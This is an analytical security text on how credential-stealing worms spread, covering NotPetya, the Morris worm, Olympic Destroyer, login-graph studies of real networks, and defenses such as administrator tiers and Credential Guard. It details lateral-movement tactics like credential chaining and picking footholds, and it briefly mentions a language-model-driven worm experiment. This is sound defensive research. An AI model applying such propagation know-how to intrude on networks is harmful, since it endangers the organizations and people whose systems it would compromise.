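A laboratory experiment with the original malware shows how NotPetya spreads when its stolen credentials do not work. In *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, Nguyen, Alain and colleagues connected 50 virtual machines (simulated computers) in one local network, all running a version of Windows 7 with the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. They released WannaCry and NotPetya separately and repeated each experiment ten times.

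| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to infect all 50 machines | 836 seconds (14 minutes) | 1,454 seconds (24 minutes) |
| Time until the second machine was infected | About 60 to 250 seconds | More than 1,200 seconds |
| Machines that infected others | More than 25 on average | 1 |
| Use of credentials | None | Tried without success |

WannaCry attacked machines as soon as it found them, and newly infected machines soon joined the attack. The number of new infections per 100 seconds rose for the first 700 seconds and then fell, partly because few uninfected machines were left. This slowdown is a small-scale example of depletion, although the early growth was not exponential. The attack also made some machines crash and restart before WannaCry infected them.

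NotPetya first scanned every address in the block, at about three seconds each, and then waited about five minutes before using the exploit. After that it infected a new machine every five seconds, so the first machine infected the other 49 in about four minutes, before any of them had started attacking. The number of infected machines therefore rose in a straight line instead of following the S-curve of the epidemic equation.

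During the scan, NotPetya also tried to log in to the other machines with credentials from the first one. This failed, and the researchers do not explain why. The network they describe had no domain controller, and a local account can log in to another machine only if that machine has the same account and password. Their results therefore do not show that NotPetya would be slower than WannaCry in a company where one administrator account works on many machines. EternalGlue spread through a network twice as large, and apparently almost fully patched, in 10 to 12 minutes.

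The delay before the exploit may also help explain the early spread at Merck, where NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds. If the copies at Merck waited five minutes before trying the exploit, as the laboratory sample did, they must have spread to those first 10,000 machines using credentials. The same reasoning applies to the seven minutes at Maersk, since the scan and the wait together took longer than that in the laboratory.

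This evidence is indirect. Several samples of NotPetya exist, and the length of the scan depends on the network. But tests in *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis NotPetya* (Gofman, 2017) also indicated that the worm used the exploits last.

### Whether to put patching or credentials first

Brough concludes that "Patching is the first line of defence", because EternalGlue and almost every major ransomware attack began with an unpatched device. The first live test supports this. If Trafigura had patched the three machines, a copy with low privileges would probably have stayed on the machine where it started. But patching only two might not have helped, since the third could have held the credentials the worm needed. NotPetya itself reached its largest victims through a supplier's update, not an unpatched device.

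Robert Graham of Errata Security takes the opposite view in *Lessons from nPetya one year later* (Security Boulevard, 2018). He imagines a company that has patched everything except one old test machine, on which an administrator is logged in. As in the example of the technician's login, that one machine is enough for the worm to take over the whole domain. Graham thinks that there will always be an unpatched machine somewhere, and that companies should therefore concentrate on not leaving administrator credentials where a worm can steal them.

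Graham also wants companies to stop giving every workstation the same local administrator account, keep desktops from connecting to one another, and reconsider which domains trust each other's administrators. Graham's example is a ransomware attack on the City of Atlanta that spread through Windows credentials but did not reach the city's airport, which had a separate domain.

Trafigura's Swiss computer was close to Graham's scenario. It lacked the patch, but a setting on the administrator accounts still contained the worm. Protecting credentials has the same weakness as patching, because a single gap can let a worm spread. A mistake in one development network later allowed the worm to reach more than 200 hosts despite the setting.

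Microsoft's position is less clear-cut than Graham's. Microsoft urges defenders to focus on the phase in which a worm gains privileges, but that phase includes exploits as well as credential theft, and Microsoft ranks it above blocking administration tools, not above patching. Microsoft's *How to mitigate rapid cyberattacks such as Petya and WannaCrypt* (2018) places exploits and privileged access side by side among four areas of defense. Gofman recommends the patch first and good credential practice second. Brough recommends patching, then restricting permissions and dividing up the network, so NCC Group and Microsoft differ mainly in emphasis.

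A company's priorities also depend on what it has already done. In November 2017 Microsoft polled 845 IT professionals who attended a webinar on these attacks. Of those who answered, 83 percent said they could patch workstations within 30 days, and 44 percent within seven. But 66 percent had not heard of Microsoft's plan for securing privileged accounts. These people chose to attend and were judging their own teams, so the patching figures may be too optimistic. Still, the poll suggests many companies patched routinely but had barely started on securing credentials. Graham attributes this to the credential problem being hard, with a solution that depends on the network, while anyone can tell a company to patch.

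Patching should usually come first, because a company can install an available patch in days but may need months to change how its administrators log in. The case for protecting credentials is stronger when the goal is to limit damage once an intruder is inside. A patch closes one flaw, while exposing fewer credentials also limits intruders who enter through the next flaw or a supplier's update. The last few unpatched machines are also hard to eliminate, and an intruder may need only one. Swift said that Trafigura had considered 99.9 percent compliance good enough in some areas, and learned from the test that it was not.

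Patching would have made even less difference in the runs that began with "God rights", because a worm that starts with an administrator's credentials does not need to find an unpatched machine.

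## Olympic Destroyer, 2018: spreading with credentials and no exploit

NotPetya used both exploits and stolen credentials, so it is hard to tell how far it would have spread with credentials alone. Olympic Destroyer, the worm that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, had no exploit and spread only by logging in to other machines. Worms had abused logins long before then, starting with the first to spread across the internet.

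### The Morris worm, 1988

The Morris worm, named after its author, Robert T. Morris, appeared on November 2, 1988. It attacked VAX and Sun computers running Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. It exploited flaws in a mail program and in finger, a service that gave out information about users.

The 1988 Morris worm guessed passwords. Unix kept encrypted passwords in a file that anyone on the machine could read, so the worm could encrypt likely guesses and look for a match. It tried variations on each user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the machine's own dictionary. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, reports that some sites found the worm had quickly broken more than half of their passwords. The worm then tried each password it had broken on other machines where the same person had an account, because people often reused passwords.

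The worm also took advantage of trust between machines. To save typing, users and administrators could list machines that were allowed to log in to theirs without a password, and the worm used these lists to pick targets. In *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley blames the password and trust problems on laxness and convenience "rather than actual bugs".

Analysts at the time thought the worm's routes served different purposes. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, the finger flaw let the worm reach distant machines, while trusted logins let it spread quickly inside a local network once it had entered one computer. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes how the worm entered a workstation at MIT's Statistics Center through a guest account with a weak password, then infected every machine there. The staff could not get rid of it because the machines kept reinfecting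 one another.

Most of the password guessing was too slow to explain how far the worm spread on the first night. Seeley calculated that a copy needed at least nine hours to work through the 432 words, but the worm had infected thousands of computers by early the next morning. Much of that spread must have come from the software flaws, trusted logins and the easiest guesses. The easy guesses mattered. Seeley cites an earlier survey in which simple variations on the account name broke 8 to 30 percent of passwords.

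Purdue University found that the worm had reinfected machines with a repaired mail program. This doesn't prove that it used credentials there, since it could still have used the finger flaw on a VAX. On a Sun, where the finger attack did not work, the worm would have needed a password or a trusted login. Eichin and Rochlis judged that repairing the mail program, repairing the finger program and replacing weak passwords were effective only in combination.

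These analyses do not break down infections by route, and the total is uncertain. The widely repeated figure of 6,000 machines comes from a guess that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's computers. GAO also cites a Harvard researcher's estimate of 1,000 to 3,000.

Seeley found that a copy of the Morris worm did not pass the passwords it broke to the copies it created, so each new copy had to start guessing again from the same built-in list.

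### How Olympic Destroyer collected accounts

Olympic Destroyer struck on February 9, 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Wi-Fi and display monitors failed, and the Olympic website went offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. The worm also disabled ski lifts and gates at a nearby resort. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in an online collection on cyber law, cites an October 2020 British government statement attributing attacks on the Games to Russia.

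Mercer and Rascagneres, of the security group Cisco Talos, published an analysis within days. The copy of the worm they examined contained a list of 44 accounts related to the Pyeongchang Games. On each machine, the worm searched for more credentials in the passwords saved by web browsers and in the memory where Windows keeps the credentials of active sessions. It then added any it found to the list in a new copy of itself. It used PsExec and WMI, the same administration tools NotPetya used, to run on other machines.

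The two researchers first assumed that the attackers had written the list of 44 accounts into the worm. They corrected this on February 13, after finding that the worm could rewrite its list and that other samples contained different accounts. The 44 accounts had come from machines where the worm had already run.

*Dissecting Olympic Destroyer* (Michel, 2018) found that the worm tried the accounts on its list one after another against each machine it located. NotPetya seemed to try only the last account it had extracted. Olympic Destroyer's rule was just as fixed, but it made the worm much less likely to overlook a useful account. The rule was also wasteful, since a copy with 44 accounts and 1,000 machines to try might make up to 44,000 login attempts, and defenders can watch for failed logins.

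### The mistaken report of an exploit

Some early reports suggested that Olympic Destroyer also used an exploit. Microsoft said it had found signs of EternalRomance, one of NotPetya's two exploits, and Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* mentioned the finding. If the finding had been correct, some of the spread might have depended on missing patches, as it did with NotPetya.

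Microsoft withdrew the claim a couple of days later. According to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, one of Microsoft's internal detection systems had flagged possible use of the exploit, but nothing confirmed it. TechTarget's *Olympic Destroyer malware more complex than first thought* (2018) had listed EternalRomance among the worm's methods, and later added a note that further analysis found no such exploit in the malware. Michel's step-by-step description of the spreading routine also contains only logins with credentials, which patching would not have stopped.

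### How the means of entry can grow

Let U be the number of uninfected machines that a worm can enter at a given moment. If the worm uses only an exploit, each infection lowers U by one, and the worm stops spreading when U reaches zero.

A worm that collects credentials also loses one target with each infection, but the credentials on the newly infected machine may give it others. If they open g machines that the worm could not enter before, U changes by g − 1. When g is 2 or more, the worm has more targets than it had before the infection.

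Suppose a company has eight fully patched machines that can all connect to one another. The worm starts on machine 1, where someone from the help desk is logged in with an account that has administrator rights on machines 2 and 3.

| Machine infected | New account found there | Machines the account opens | Machines open but not yet infected (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help desk | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Server technician | 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
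| 3 | None | None | 3 |
| 4 | Database administrator | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | None | None | 2 |
| 6 | None | None | 1 |
| 7 | None | None | 0 |

The help desk account does not give access to machines 4, 5 and 6. The worm can enter them because a server technician has an active session on machine 2. On machine 4, it finds the account that gives access to machine 7. It never enters machine 8 because nobody with administrator rights on that machine has logged in to any of the other seven.

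The worm's list of accounts grows as it spreads, but its reach from machine 1 stays at six machines. As the worm nears that limit, more of the accounts it finds are ones it already has or ones that open only infected machines, and g falls to zero. If the technician had logged out and left no credentials on machine 2, the worm would have stopped after three machines.

A worm's reach can still change during an outbreak as people log in and out. If an administrator logs in to an infected machine to investigate, the worm may steal the credentials it needs to spread further.

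### Passing the list to new copies

In the example, the copies do not need to share the credentials they find, because the copy on machine 2 can connect to every other machine and use the technician's account itself. Sharing credentials becomes important when firewalls or separate networks block some connections.

Michel illustrates this with three computers, which could be a laptop, a file server and a payroll server. An administrator whose account works on both servers is logged in to the laptop. The laptop can connect only to the file server, which can connect to the payroll server. A worm on the laptop can steal the administrator's credentials and use them to copy itself to the file server. Nobody is logged in to the file server, so the new copy has no credentials to steal there and can enter the payroll server only if it carries the administrator's credentials with it.

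Olympic Destroyer had two versions, and only one passed stolen accounts on to its copies. The version in the Pyeongchang network used newly stolen accounts to spread from the machine where it found them, but the copies it sent carried only the old list. Michel considers this a bug. The version found at Atos, a French IT company that worked for the Games, did the same when it spread through WMI, but included the new accounts when it spread through PsExec.

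Every copy of the Pyeongchang version carried the original 44 accounts, which could open machines however far they were from where the worm started. Each copy could also use any accounts it found on its own machine. Michel's conclusion that this version could spread only "one hop" is therefore true only of the accounts it stole along the way.

The attackers may have left PsExec out of the Pyeongchang version on purpose. Michel suggests they already had enough access there, or expected network monitoring to detect the tool. The files' timestamps indicate that they built the two versions about five minutes apart, though timestamps are easy to forge.

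The samples support this reading of the code. Michel compared the account lists in 35 samples, after removing accounts that came from researchers' own test machines. All 23 samples of the Pyeongchang version had the same list. The 12 from Atos had five different lists. All five shared one batch of accounts, and the worm had added other batches as it took different paths through the network. It had apparently started at Atos with only two stolen accounts.

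This is good evidence that the list grew as the worm spread, but weaker evidence that the additions helped it spread, because the lists record which credentials the worm had collected, not which account it used to log in to each machine. The copy with list ADE had come from a machine where the worm already carried A and D, but the worm may have made every one of those logins with an account from batch A.

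They also suggest that copies on different paths did not exchange accounts. Each copy inherited its parent's list, and no sample combined batches B and C. If a batch B account worked on a machine that only a copy with list AC could reach, the worm could not use it. A shared store of credentials, like the one in the 2026 Toronto experiment with a worm driven by a language model, removes that restriction.

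Passing on the list also let the worm keep accounts that existed only on a machine it had disabled. Its destructive part shut each machine down after an hour and left it unable to restart. Kaspersky found a later version of this part, apparently built about two hours after the attack on the ski resorts began, that shut the machine down without waiting an hour. The attackers seem to have wanted immediate disruption, even if it meant the worm spread less.

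### What the attackers had prepared

According to Kaspersky, the attackers behind Olympic Destroyer already had administrator accounts in the affected networks, so the worm did not have to find its first useful account itself. Kaspersky reports that they moved through these networks by hand before releasing the worm, probably to look for a good place to start it. They entered a machine at one resort hotel on February 6, three days before the opening ceremony. They launched the worm there from the server that controlled the ski lifts and gates. Recorded Future reports that the attackers had targeted an IT provider before December 2017.

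This preparation may also explain the 44 accounts. Mercer and Rascagneres found that the program had collected them from infected machines, while Michel found that the Pyeongchang version never passed on a longer list. Both findings can be right if the attackers ran the program on machines they already controlled and then released a copy containing the list it had collected.

We can therefore learn little from the Pyeongchang outbreak about how far a worm could get from one ordinary account. With enough administrator accounts at the start, the worm might have been able to enter most of the network before it stole anything. The Atos outbreak is a better test because the worm began with only two accounts, but we can't tell from 12 samples how many machines it infected or what rights those accounts had. The record from South Korea is also incomplete, because the largest outbreak Kaspersky investigated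 was at a hotel that had not uploaded any samples to the public malware database researchers relied on.

The worm did not spread far beyond its targets. Kaspersky's list of breached networks consists of a supplier of ski-resort automation software, two resort hotels, Atos and a network attached to the Games' website. A machine name in one sample might belong to a European tax information system in Austria, but Kaspersky could not rule out that the machine belonged to Atos.

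All of these organizations had some connection to the Games or nearby resorts, but the worm may not have spread between them by itself. Kaspersky identified at least three independent starting points, at Atos, the hotels and the Games' server. None of the samples Michel compared contained accounts from both Atos and the Pyeongchang network, so the attackers probably released the worm separately in each.

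## How far stolen credentials reach: login data from real networks

In the example of eight machines, the worm never entered machine 8 because no account it could steal worked there. A company can find limits like this in its own network if it knows who has administrator rights on each machine and who has logged in where. Several groups of researchers have done this with data from real networks.

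### The login graph

A login graph is a map with an arrow from machine A to machine B wherever a credential on A gives administrator access to B. An intruder on A can steal the credential, enter B, and look there for credentials to other machines. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (Powell, 2019) calls this "credential chaining".

A machine's reach is the number of other machines an intruder can enter from it by following the arrows, in one step or several. In the eight-machine example, machine 1 has a reach of six. A worm can get from machine 1 to machine 7, but machine 7 has a reach of zero because no credential on it opens another machine.

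A worm that spreads only by stolen credentials can reach only the machines that a chain of arrows connects to its starting point. This limit therefore depends on where the worm starts, unlike the size of the unpatched pool. The epidemic equation has a single ceiling because it assumes every infected machine can attack every other.

Some arrows are nearly permanent because a Windows machine always stores the credentials of its local accounts. If one of these accounts also has administrator rights on other machines, the arrow stays until someone removes those rights. Other arrows exist only while an administrator's credentials are in a machine's memory. Powell drew the graph of one network with and without these temporary arrows, which shows how much of the reach came from active sessions.

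### One Windows network, with and without sessions

The network had 3,791 machines, which Powell reduced to 3,389 by merging those that belonged to the same user or were nearly identical. Local administrator accounts created 8,747 arrows between them. The average reach was 2.9 machines. Nearly 900 machines had no arrows at all, and about 42 percent of the arrows led to just two machines. An intruder with only local accounts would usually have been stuck after a step or two.

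Powell identified 56 machines that were much more dangerous than the average, and two of these each had a reach of 80. One gave direct access to 73 machines. The other gave direct access to 26 and led to the rest through chains of up to five steps, so reviewing that account's own rights would not have revealed its full reach. All 56 were workstations, which are the machines most exposed to phishing emails.

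Powell then added active sessions, using seven days of login records. Administrators had left usable credentials on 362 machines, about 10 percent of the total. The administrators' accounts had rights on so many machines that the number of arrows rose to 547,334, more than 60 times the earlier count. The average reach rose from 2.9 to 373.

Few machines had a reach close to that average. Only 35 of about 2,000 local administrator accounts could reach any of the sessions, so roughly 3,200 machines must still have had a reach of about three. For the average to be 373, the 400 or so machines with a session, or with a route to one, must have had an average reach of more than 3,000, which is most of the network. An intruder could therefore reach either most of the network or very little of it, depending on whether the starting machine was one of those 400. The first live test of the rebuilt NotPetya,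 in which the worm took over all 107 hosts after exploiting three, fits the same pattern.

Powell reports these figures only to demonstrate the method and warns against generalizing from them. They are specific to one network and, in Powell's words, "of no interest to a general audience". A company that gives its staff more local rights, or whose administrators log in to fewer machines, would get different numbers.

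The model also assumes that credential theft always works and goes unnoticed, and it leaves out firewalls, so it may overstate how far a real intruder would get. But Powell worked from lists of who has rights on each machine. Those lists don't show when two machines share a local administrator password, so the graph is missing any arrows that shared passwords would add.

### Knowing where the sessions are

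All intruders who start on a given machine can reach the same machines, but some need more logins than others to get to a useful one. Powell compared an intruder who knows where the privileged sessions are with one who picks the next machine at random.

In Powell's example, an intruder has taken over a machine where an administrator is logged in, and that administrator has rights on 22 other machines. A more powerful administrator, with rights on 2,450 machines, is logged in to one of those 22. An intruder who knows this goes straight to that machine and gains access to 2,429 new ones. An intruder who picks one of the 22 at random gains 110 on average. That average is about 2,429 divided by 22, so the other 21 machines must have given access to practically nothing new.

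An intruder who tries the 22 machines in random order will reach the important one after 11 or 12 attempts on average, but each extra attempt adds to the risk of detection if defenders are watching. Elsewhere in the study, Powell assumes a 10 percent chance that defenders detect each new login and end the attack. At that rate, the informed intruder gets into the important machine undetected 90 percent of the time, and the random intruder about 37 percent of the time.

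This machine was chosen to illustrate a large difference, but many others in the network were similar. Powell found 348 machines with a session that an intruder could use to reach a more powerful account on a neighboring machine. Many of these steps gave access to more than 1,000 additional machines.

Intruders gain less from less precise knowledge of a network. In *D2M*, Freitas, Wicker and colleagues (2020) simulated intruders on three maps of real logins, two from Microsoft and one from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and counted the machines each intruder passed through to reach the domain controller. The informed intruders knew which machines had the most connections, but not where the useful credentials were. The researchers had no data on the credentials, so they assigned credentials to machines at random.

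| Network | Informed intruder, plentiful administrator credentials | Random intruder, plentiful administrator credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 100 machines | 19 | 25 |
| Microsoft, 2,039 machines | 33 to 36 | 46 |
| Los Alamos, 14,813 machines | 18 to 22 | 45 |

(The ranges cover two ways of using the knowledge.) The advantage was less reliable when administrator credentials were scarcer. At the middle of three levels of availability, the informed intruders at Los Alamos needed 88 or 128 machines, and the random one needed 90. Well-connected machines are a good guess when administrator credentials are common, but when they are scarce, a useful administrator may not have logged in to those machines.

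### Heat-ray: chained logins in a very large organization

Ten years before Powell, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon of Microsoft measured the same danger in a much larger network. Their paper, *Heat-ray* (2009), used eight and a half days of logins from March 2007 at an unnamed organization with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. They called the chaining of stolen logins an "identity snowball attack".

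They picked 1,000 machines at random from those where at least one person had logged in. From 981 of them, an intruder could have taken over more than 1,000 others. They did not report how many more, for confidentiality reasons, so the actual number could have been 1,100 or 150,000.

This result looks far worse than Powell's, in which only about a tenth of machines gave access to any others, partly because the two studies measured different things. Dunagan and colleagues left out machines that nobody had used that week and counted ordinary users' logins, while Powell's sessions belonged to administrators. Also, 1,000 machines was only half a percent of their network. But some of the difference was probably real, because they found machines on which groups of thousands of accounts had administrator rights.

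The 981 figure also assumes that timing doesn't matter, so a login on Monday and another on Thursday can be part of the same chain. The researchers also tested the opposite assumption, that a ticket disappears from a machine immediately after the login. An intruder could then steal only the tickets of people who logged in after the machine had been taken over. Starting from 100 random machines, the median intruder still controlled over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days. Removing credentials promptly would have slowed the attack in this organization but not contained it.

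### How many footholds an intruder needs

A foothold is a machine an intruder has already entered by other means, such as an exploit or a phishing email. If only some machines hold a useful session, an intruder with more footholds is more likely to find one.

Suppose that 10 percent of machines have a session that opens the whole network, and that each foothold is equally likely to be one of them, regardless of the others. The probability that a given foothold lacks such a session is 0.9, and the probability that all 30 footholds lack one is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.04. So the intruder finds at least one with probability

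1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

| Footholds | Machines with a useful session | Probability of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 96% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% |

Removing sessions does better than patching in the table mainly because the third row cuts sessions to a tenth, while the second cuts footholds only to a sixth. Cutting footholds to a tenth instead, from 30 to 3, would give 27 percent, almost the same as the third row. The result depends roughly on the product of the two numbers, which is the expected number of footholds with a useful session. That product is 3 in the first row and 0.05 in the last, so a company gains most by working on both.

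Neither assumption is quite true. Footholds are not independent, because machines in the same department have similar software and the same administrators. If all 30 unpatched machines are in a laboratory where no administrator ever logs in, the intruder finds no administrator credentials to steal. But the intruder needs only one of the 30 if they are old servers that all run a program under the same company-wide account.

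How an intruder gets in also matters. In Powell's network, 78 of 1,877 workstations (about 4 percent) were one step from a domain administrator's session. An intruder who took over five random workstations by phishing would have had a 19 percent chance of getting at least one of these, and with 30 workstations the chance would have been 72 percent.

In Powell's data, machines with access to a session could reach most of the others, so the assumption that a useful session gives access to the whole network roughly holds there. In a company that limits its administrators' rights more strictly, one session may give access to only one department, and the intruder then needs another to continue.

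### Why the pool of credentials renews itself

Once a company patches a machine, it normally stays patched, leaving one fewer target for that exploit. The number of targets grows again only if someone connects an unpatched machine.

Changing a password has a less lasting effect. The stolen copy stops working for new logins, but the next time the administrator logs in to the infected machine, the intruder can steal the new credential from its memory. That credential opens the same machines as the old one. The arrow in the login graph remains because the administrator still has the same rights and still habitually logs in to the infected machine.

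Dunagan and colleagues assumed in their model that people keep logging in to the same machines for their work, so an intruder who arrives after a user has logged out only needs to wait for the next login. They describe this as a worst case, since some logins never recur.

More recent data suggest that many do. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, analyzed 102 days of logins from 270 users and 338 computers in an unnamed organization. There were 14,249 sessions but only 1,015 different combinations of user and computer, so the average combination occurred 14 times. New combinations kept appearing throughout the period. An intruder who has used every available route today may therefore find another tomorrow, even if nobody has changed the network's settings.

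The time of day also matters. Ngo placed these login records on an artificial company network and simulated intruders trying to reach a domain administrator's account. Their success rate correlated with the number of open sessions (0.59) and was highest in periods such as working hours. It had almost no correlation with the number of new combinations (0.07), although a burst of them in the sixth week noticeably helped the intruders.

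Malware can benefit from new logins only while it remains on a machine. NotPetya's one-hour limit left little time for them, but a quieter intruder can stay on one laptop for weeks until someone with wider access logs in.

### Removing arrows from the graph

Defenders can limit how far stolen credentials reach by removing administrator rights, keeping powerful accounts off ordinary machines, or blocking connections between machines. Choosing among the millions of possible changes is hard because most would have little effect or would stop someone from working.

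The program Heat-ray makes these suggestions. It looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into separate parts, proposes removing them to an administrator, and learns from the answers which changes are acceptable. Over ten rounds it made 9,000 proposals, of which the researchers judged 1,745 practical. These changes reduced the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 in 1,000 to 41. The first round alone reduced it to 453, mainly by removing administrator rights from very large groups. The ten rounds took under three hours, not counting the time to make the changes.

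Simple rules did much worse than Heat-ray. Removing the rights of 167 large groups still left more than 500 of 1,000 machines dangerous. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left more than 770, and doing both left more than 240. Rules applied to one account or group at a time miss chains in which every link seems reasonable. The 41 machines that were still dangerous after Heat-ray are probably hard to make safe, because administrators have to log in somewhere.

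Reducing the number of powerful credentials does not always help by itself. In a simulation by Freitas and colleagues, making administrator credentials scarce stopped attacks from succeeding on the 100-machine network. On the Los Alamos network, where machines had many more connections, about 98 percent of attacks still succeeded, though the intruders had to pass through more machines.

### Separate administrator tiers

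A company with administrator tiers divides its machines by how much damage an intruder could do from them, and gives each administrator a separate account for each tier. *Securing Sideways* (Schroder and Park, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which Tier 0 holds the domain controllers and the machines that manage them, Tier 1 holds the shared servers, and Tier 2 holds the laptops, desktops and phones. Windows blocks logins from accounts in other tiers, so a domain administrator cannot leave a powerful credential on a laptop, even by mistake.

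This removes the upward arrows from the login graph. Schroder and Park compare the tiers to watertight compartments in a ship. A tier can still be large, however. A help-desk account that can log in to every laptop would let a worm spread through all of Tier 2, and in Powell's network workstations made up about half of all machines. An intruder who gets into Tier 0 can create accounts for any tier.

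Schroder and Park argue from worked scenarios and do not measure the effect, but Powell has data from real networks. Almost all administrators at the highest level logged in to machines below it, and an intruder who had compromised one group of lower-level administrators could use those sessions to reach about 3,000 more machines.

Tiers take time and money, since staff must review every group's rights, manage several accounts per person and sometimes buy extra hardware. Ngo also describes how networks drift away from the model as administrators misconfigure settings or log in where they shouldn't.

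### Keeping credentials off other machines

Powell estimated the effect of two Windows defenses by redrawing the graph as it would look with each in place. One bars local accounts from logging in over the network, so an attacker who steals a local administrator's password from one machine can't use it to log in to the next. The other, Remote Credential Guard, keeps an administrator's reusable credentials off the remote machine during a remote desktop session.

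| | Without the defense | With it |
|---|---|---|
| **Barring remote logins by local accounts** | | |
| Arrows from local administrator rights | 8,747 | 6,590 |
| Average reach without sessions | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| **Remote Credential Guard on every machine** | | |
| Arrows, including sessions | 547,334 | 431,401 |
| Average reach | 373 | 270 |
| Domain administrator sessions with exposed credentials | 35 | 25 |
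| Sessions one step from a domain administrator's | 149 | 94 |

Barring local accounts had little effect on the average reach, which was already low, but it greatly reduced the reach of some of the most dangerous machines. One of the two machines with a reach of 80 fell to 3. The other fell only to 67, because most of its access came from group membership, which this setting does not affect.

Remote Credential Guard reduced the average reach by 28 percent, but it would hinder an intruder with many footholds less than that. If the share of machines with a useful session fell from 10 to 7.5 percent, the chance of finding one from 30 footholds would drop only from 96 to 90 percent. Remote Credential Guard also helped mainly on servers, so the danger from a phished workstation did not change. While a session is open, an intruder in full control of the machine can still act as the user, even with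 no credential to steal.

Companies can also limit how many credentials a machine stores. Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, using login records from Los Alamos. They linked two computers whenever the same user had logged in to both, and looked for the largest group of connected computers.

Theory predicts a sudden change. Imagine n computers that each store d credentials, drawn at random from m users. Each credential is then on about nd/m computers. An intruder who arrives at a computer with one stolen credential finds d − 1 others there, and so gains access to about

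c = d(d − 1)n/m

new computers. If c is below 1, the chain usually dies out and every connected group stays small. Above 1, a single group takes in a large part of the network. The same threshold applied to the number of newly opened machines in the eight-machine example. With 1,000 computers and 10,000 users, c is 0.6 when each computer stores three credentials and 1.2 when it stores four.

The real records behaved this way only when the researchers also limited how many computers each user could be logged in to. The largest group had 26 computers with both limits at three, and 1,476 with both at five. When the researchers limited only the credentials stored on each computer, the largest group shrank gradually and fell below a tenth of its original size only at a limit of two. A few accounts logged in to so many computers that they kept the network connected. The researchers doubt that a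 limit of two credentials per computer, or any limit on users, would be practical.

Their groups are an upper bound on reach, because every link counts in both directions, whether or not the user has administrator rights. Many login records are also of no use to an intruder. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) began with 784 million successful logins between 2,327 machines at Dropbox and discarded more than 99 percent of them. Many were print jobs and similar events that gave the user no control over the other machine, and most of the rest were low-risk automated tasks.

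### Unique passwords, second factors, firewalls and revocation

Giving each machine its own local administrator password removes the arrows between machines that would otherwise share a password. None of these studies measured the effect, because none had data on shared passwords. The benefit should be largest where a company set up all its machines from the same template. Separate local passwords don't remove the arrows created by domain accounts, which provided most of the arrows in Powell's network.

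Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. However, SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) points out that an intruder who takes over an active session doesn't have to log in, because the user has already supplied both factors. Password vaults and frequent password changes don't prevent this either.

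In 2024, criminals used passwords stolen from a contractor's computer to enter several companies' accounts at the data-storage firm Snowflake. SpecterOps, which sells software for analyzing login graphs, uses this case as an example and argues that the contractor's machine almost certainly had open sessions that would have let the criminals in anyway. That may be true, but the criminals used passwords, and a second factor would probably have stopped them.

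Network segmentation uses firewalls to block connections between groups of machines. An arrow from machine A to machine B in the login graph is of no use to an intruder if A can't contact B. The intruder can sometimes get around the block through a third machine that is allowed to contact both, as with the laptop, the file server and the payroll server. Segmentation therefore works best when few machines connect the separate parts.

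Revoking a credential means canceling it before it expires. This removes every arrow that depends on the credential, wherever the intruder has copied it. Otherwise, a stolen credential can keep working until it expires, and Hagberg and colleagues report that a Windows ticket is valid for 10 hours by default and renewable for a week.

Defenders can only revoke a stolen credential if they know it was stolen. Hopper looks for chains of logins in which a person switches to someone else's account and then enters a machine that their own account can't access. It caught 309 of 327 attacks, nearly all simulated, with fewer than nine false alarms a day. But Ho and colleagues designed it for human intruders, and a security team that reviews alerts once a day would respond far too late to stop a worm as fast as NotPetya.

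### Windows defaults in 2025 and 2026

Many of these defenses have existed for a decade or more, but they help only if they are turned on. Schroder and Park wrote in 2025 that Active Directory by default lets any user log in to any device, and that Windows by default caches the credentials of an administrator who logs in to someone's laptop. An ordinary user's login does not create an arrow, because it carries no administrator rights. But the Active Directory default also lets powerful administrators log in to laptops, which tiers are meant to prevent.

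Their description of caching is too broad for newer machines. In a 2022 version of Windows 11, Microsoft began turning on Credential Guard by default for eligible business computers, and it later did the same in Windows Server 2025. Credential Guard isolates some of the credentials held in memory. Older computers and those without the necessary hardware do not get it automatically. Windows also includes a tool that gives each machine a unique local administrator password, but a company has to set it up. A company also has to create administrator tiers itself, because someone must decide which machines and accounts belong in each.

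There is little good evidence of how far stolen credentials would reach in a typical company today. In a product sheet, SpecterOps (2025) states that on average more than 70 percent of users in a Windows domain have at least one path to its most privileged systems. Ngo cites a similar figure, but it appears to come from the same company. SpecterOps does not explain in the sheet how it chose the networks, and it also counts paths that use permissions, such as the right to reset another user's password or to add oneself to a powerful group. The share of users with a path that relies on stolen logins alone could be much lower.

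## Shai-Hulud, 2025–2026: stolen publishing tokens that cross company boundaries

Every login graph in those studies ends at the edge of one organization, as Windows logins usually do. The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025, steals publishing tokens that let it change software other companies install, so it can spread between companies whose networks aren't connected.

### What a publishing token gives access to

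Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are code that other people have published for reuse. A package registry stores packages and delivers them on request. npm, the main registry for the programming language JavaScript, is the largest. GitHub, which owns npm and also hosts the source code of many projects, reports that developers publish over 30,000 packages to npm each day.

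Packages often depend on other packages, so installing one can bring in dozens more. Many projects accept any newer version within a set range, and the next install downloads it without anyone deciding to update. An npm package can also include a script that runs automatically on the computer when the package is installed.

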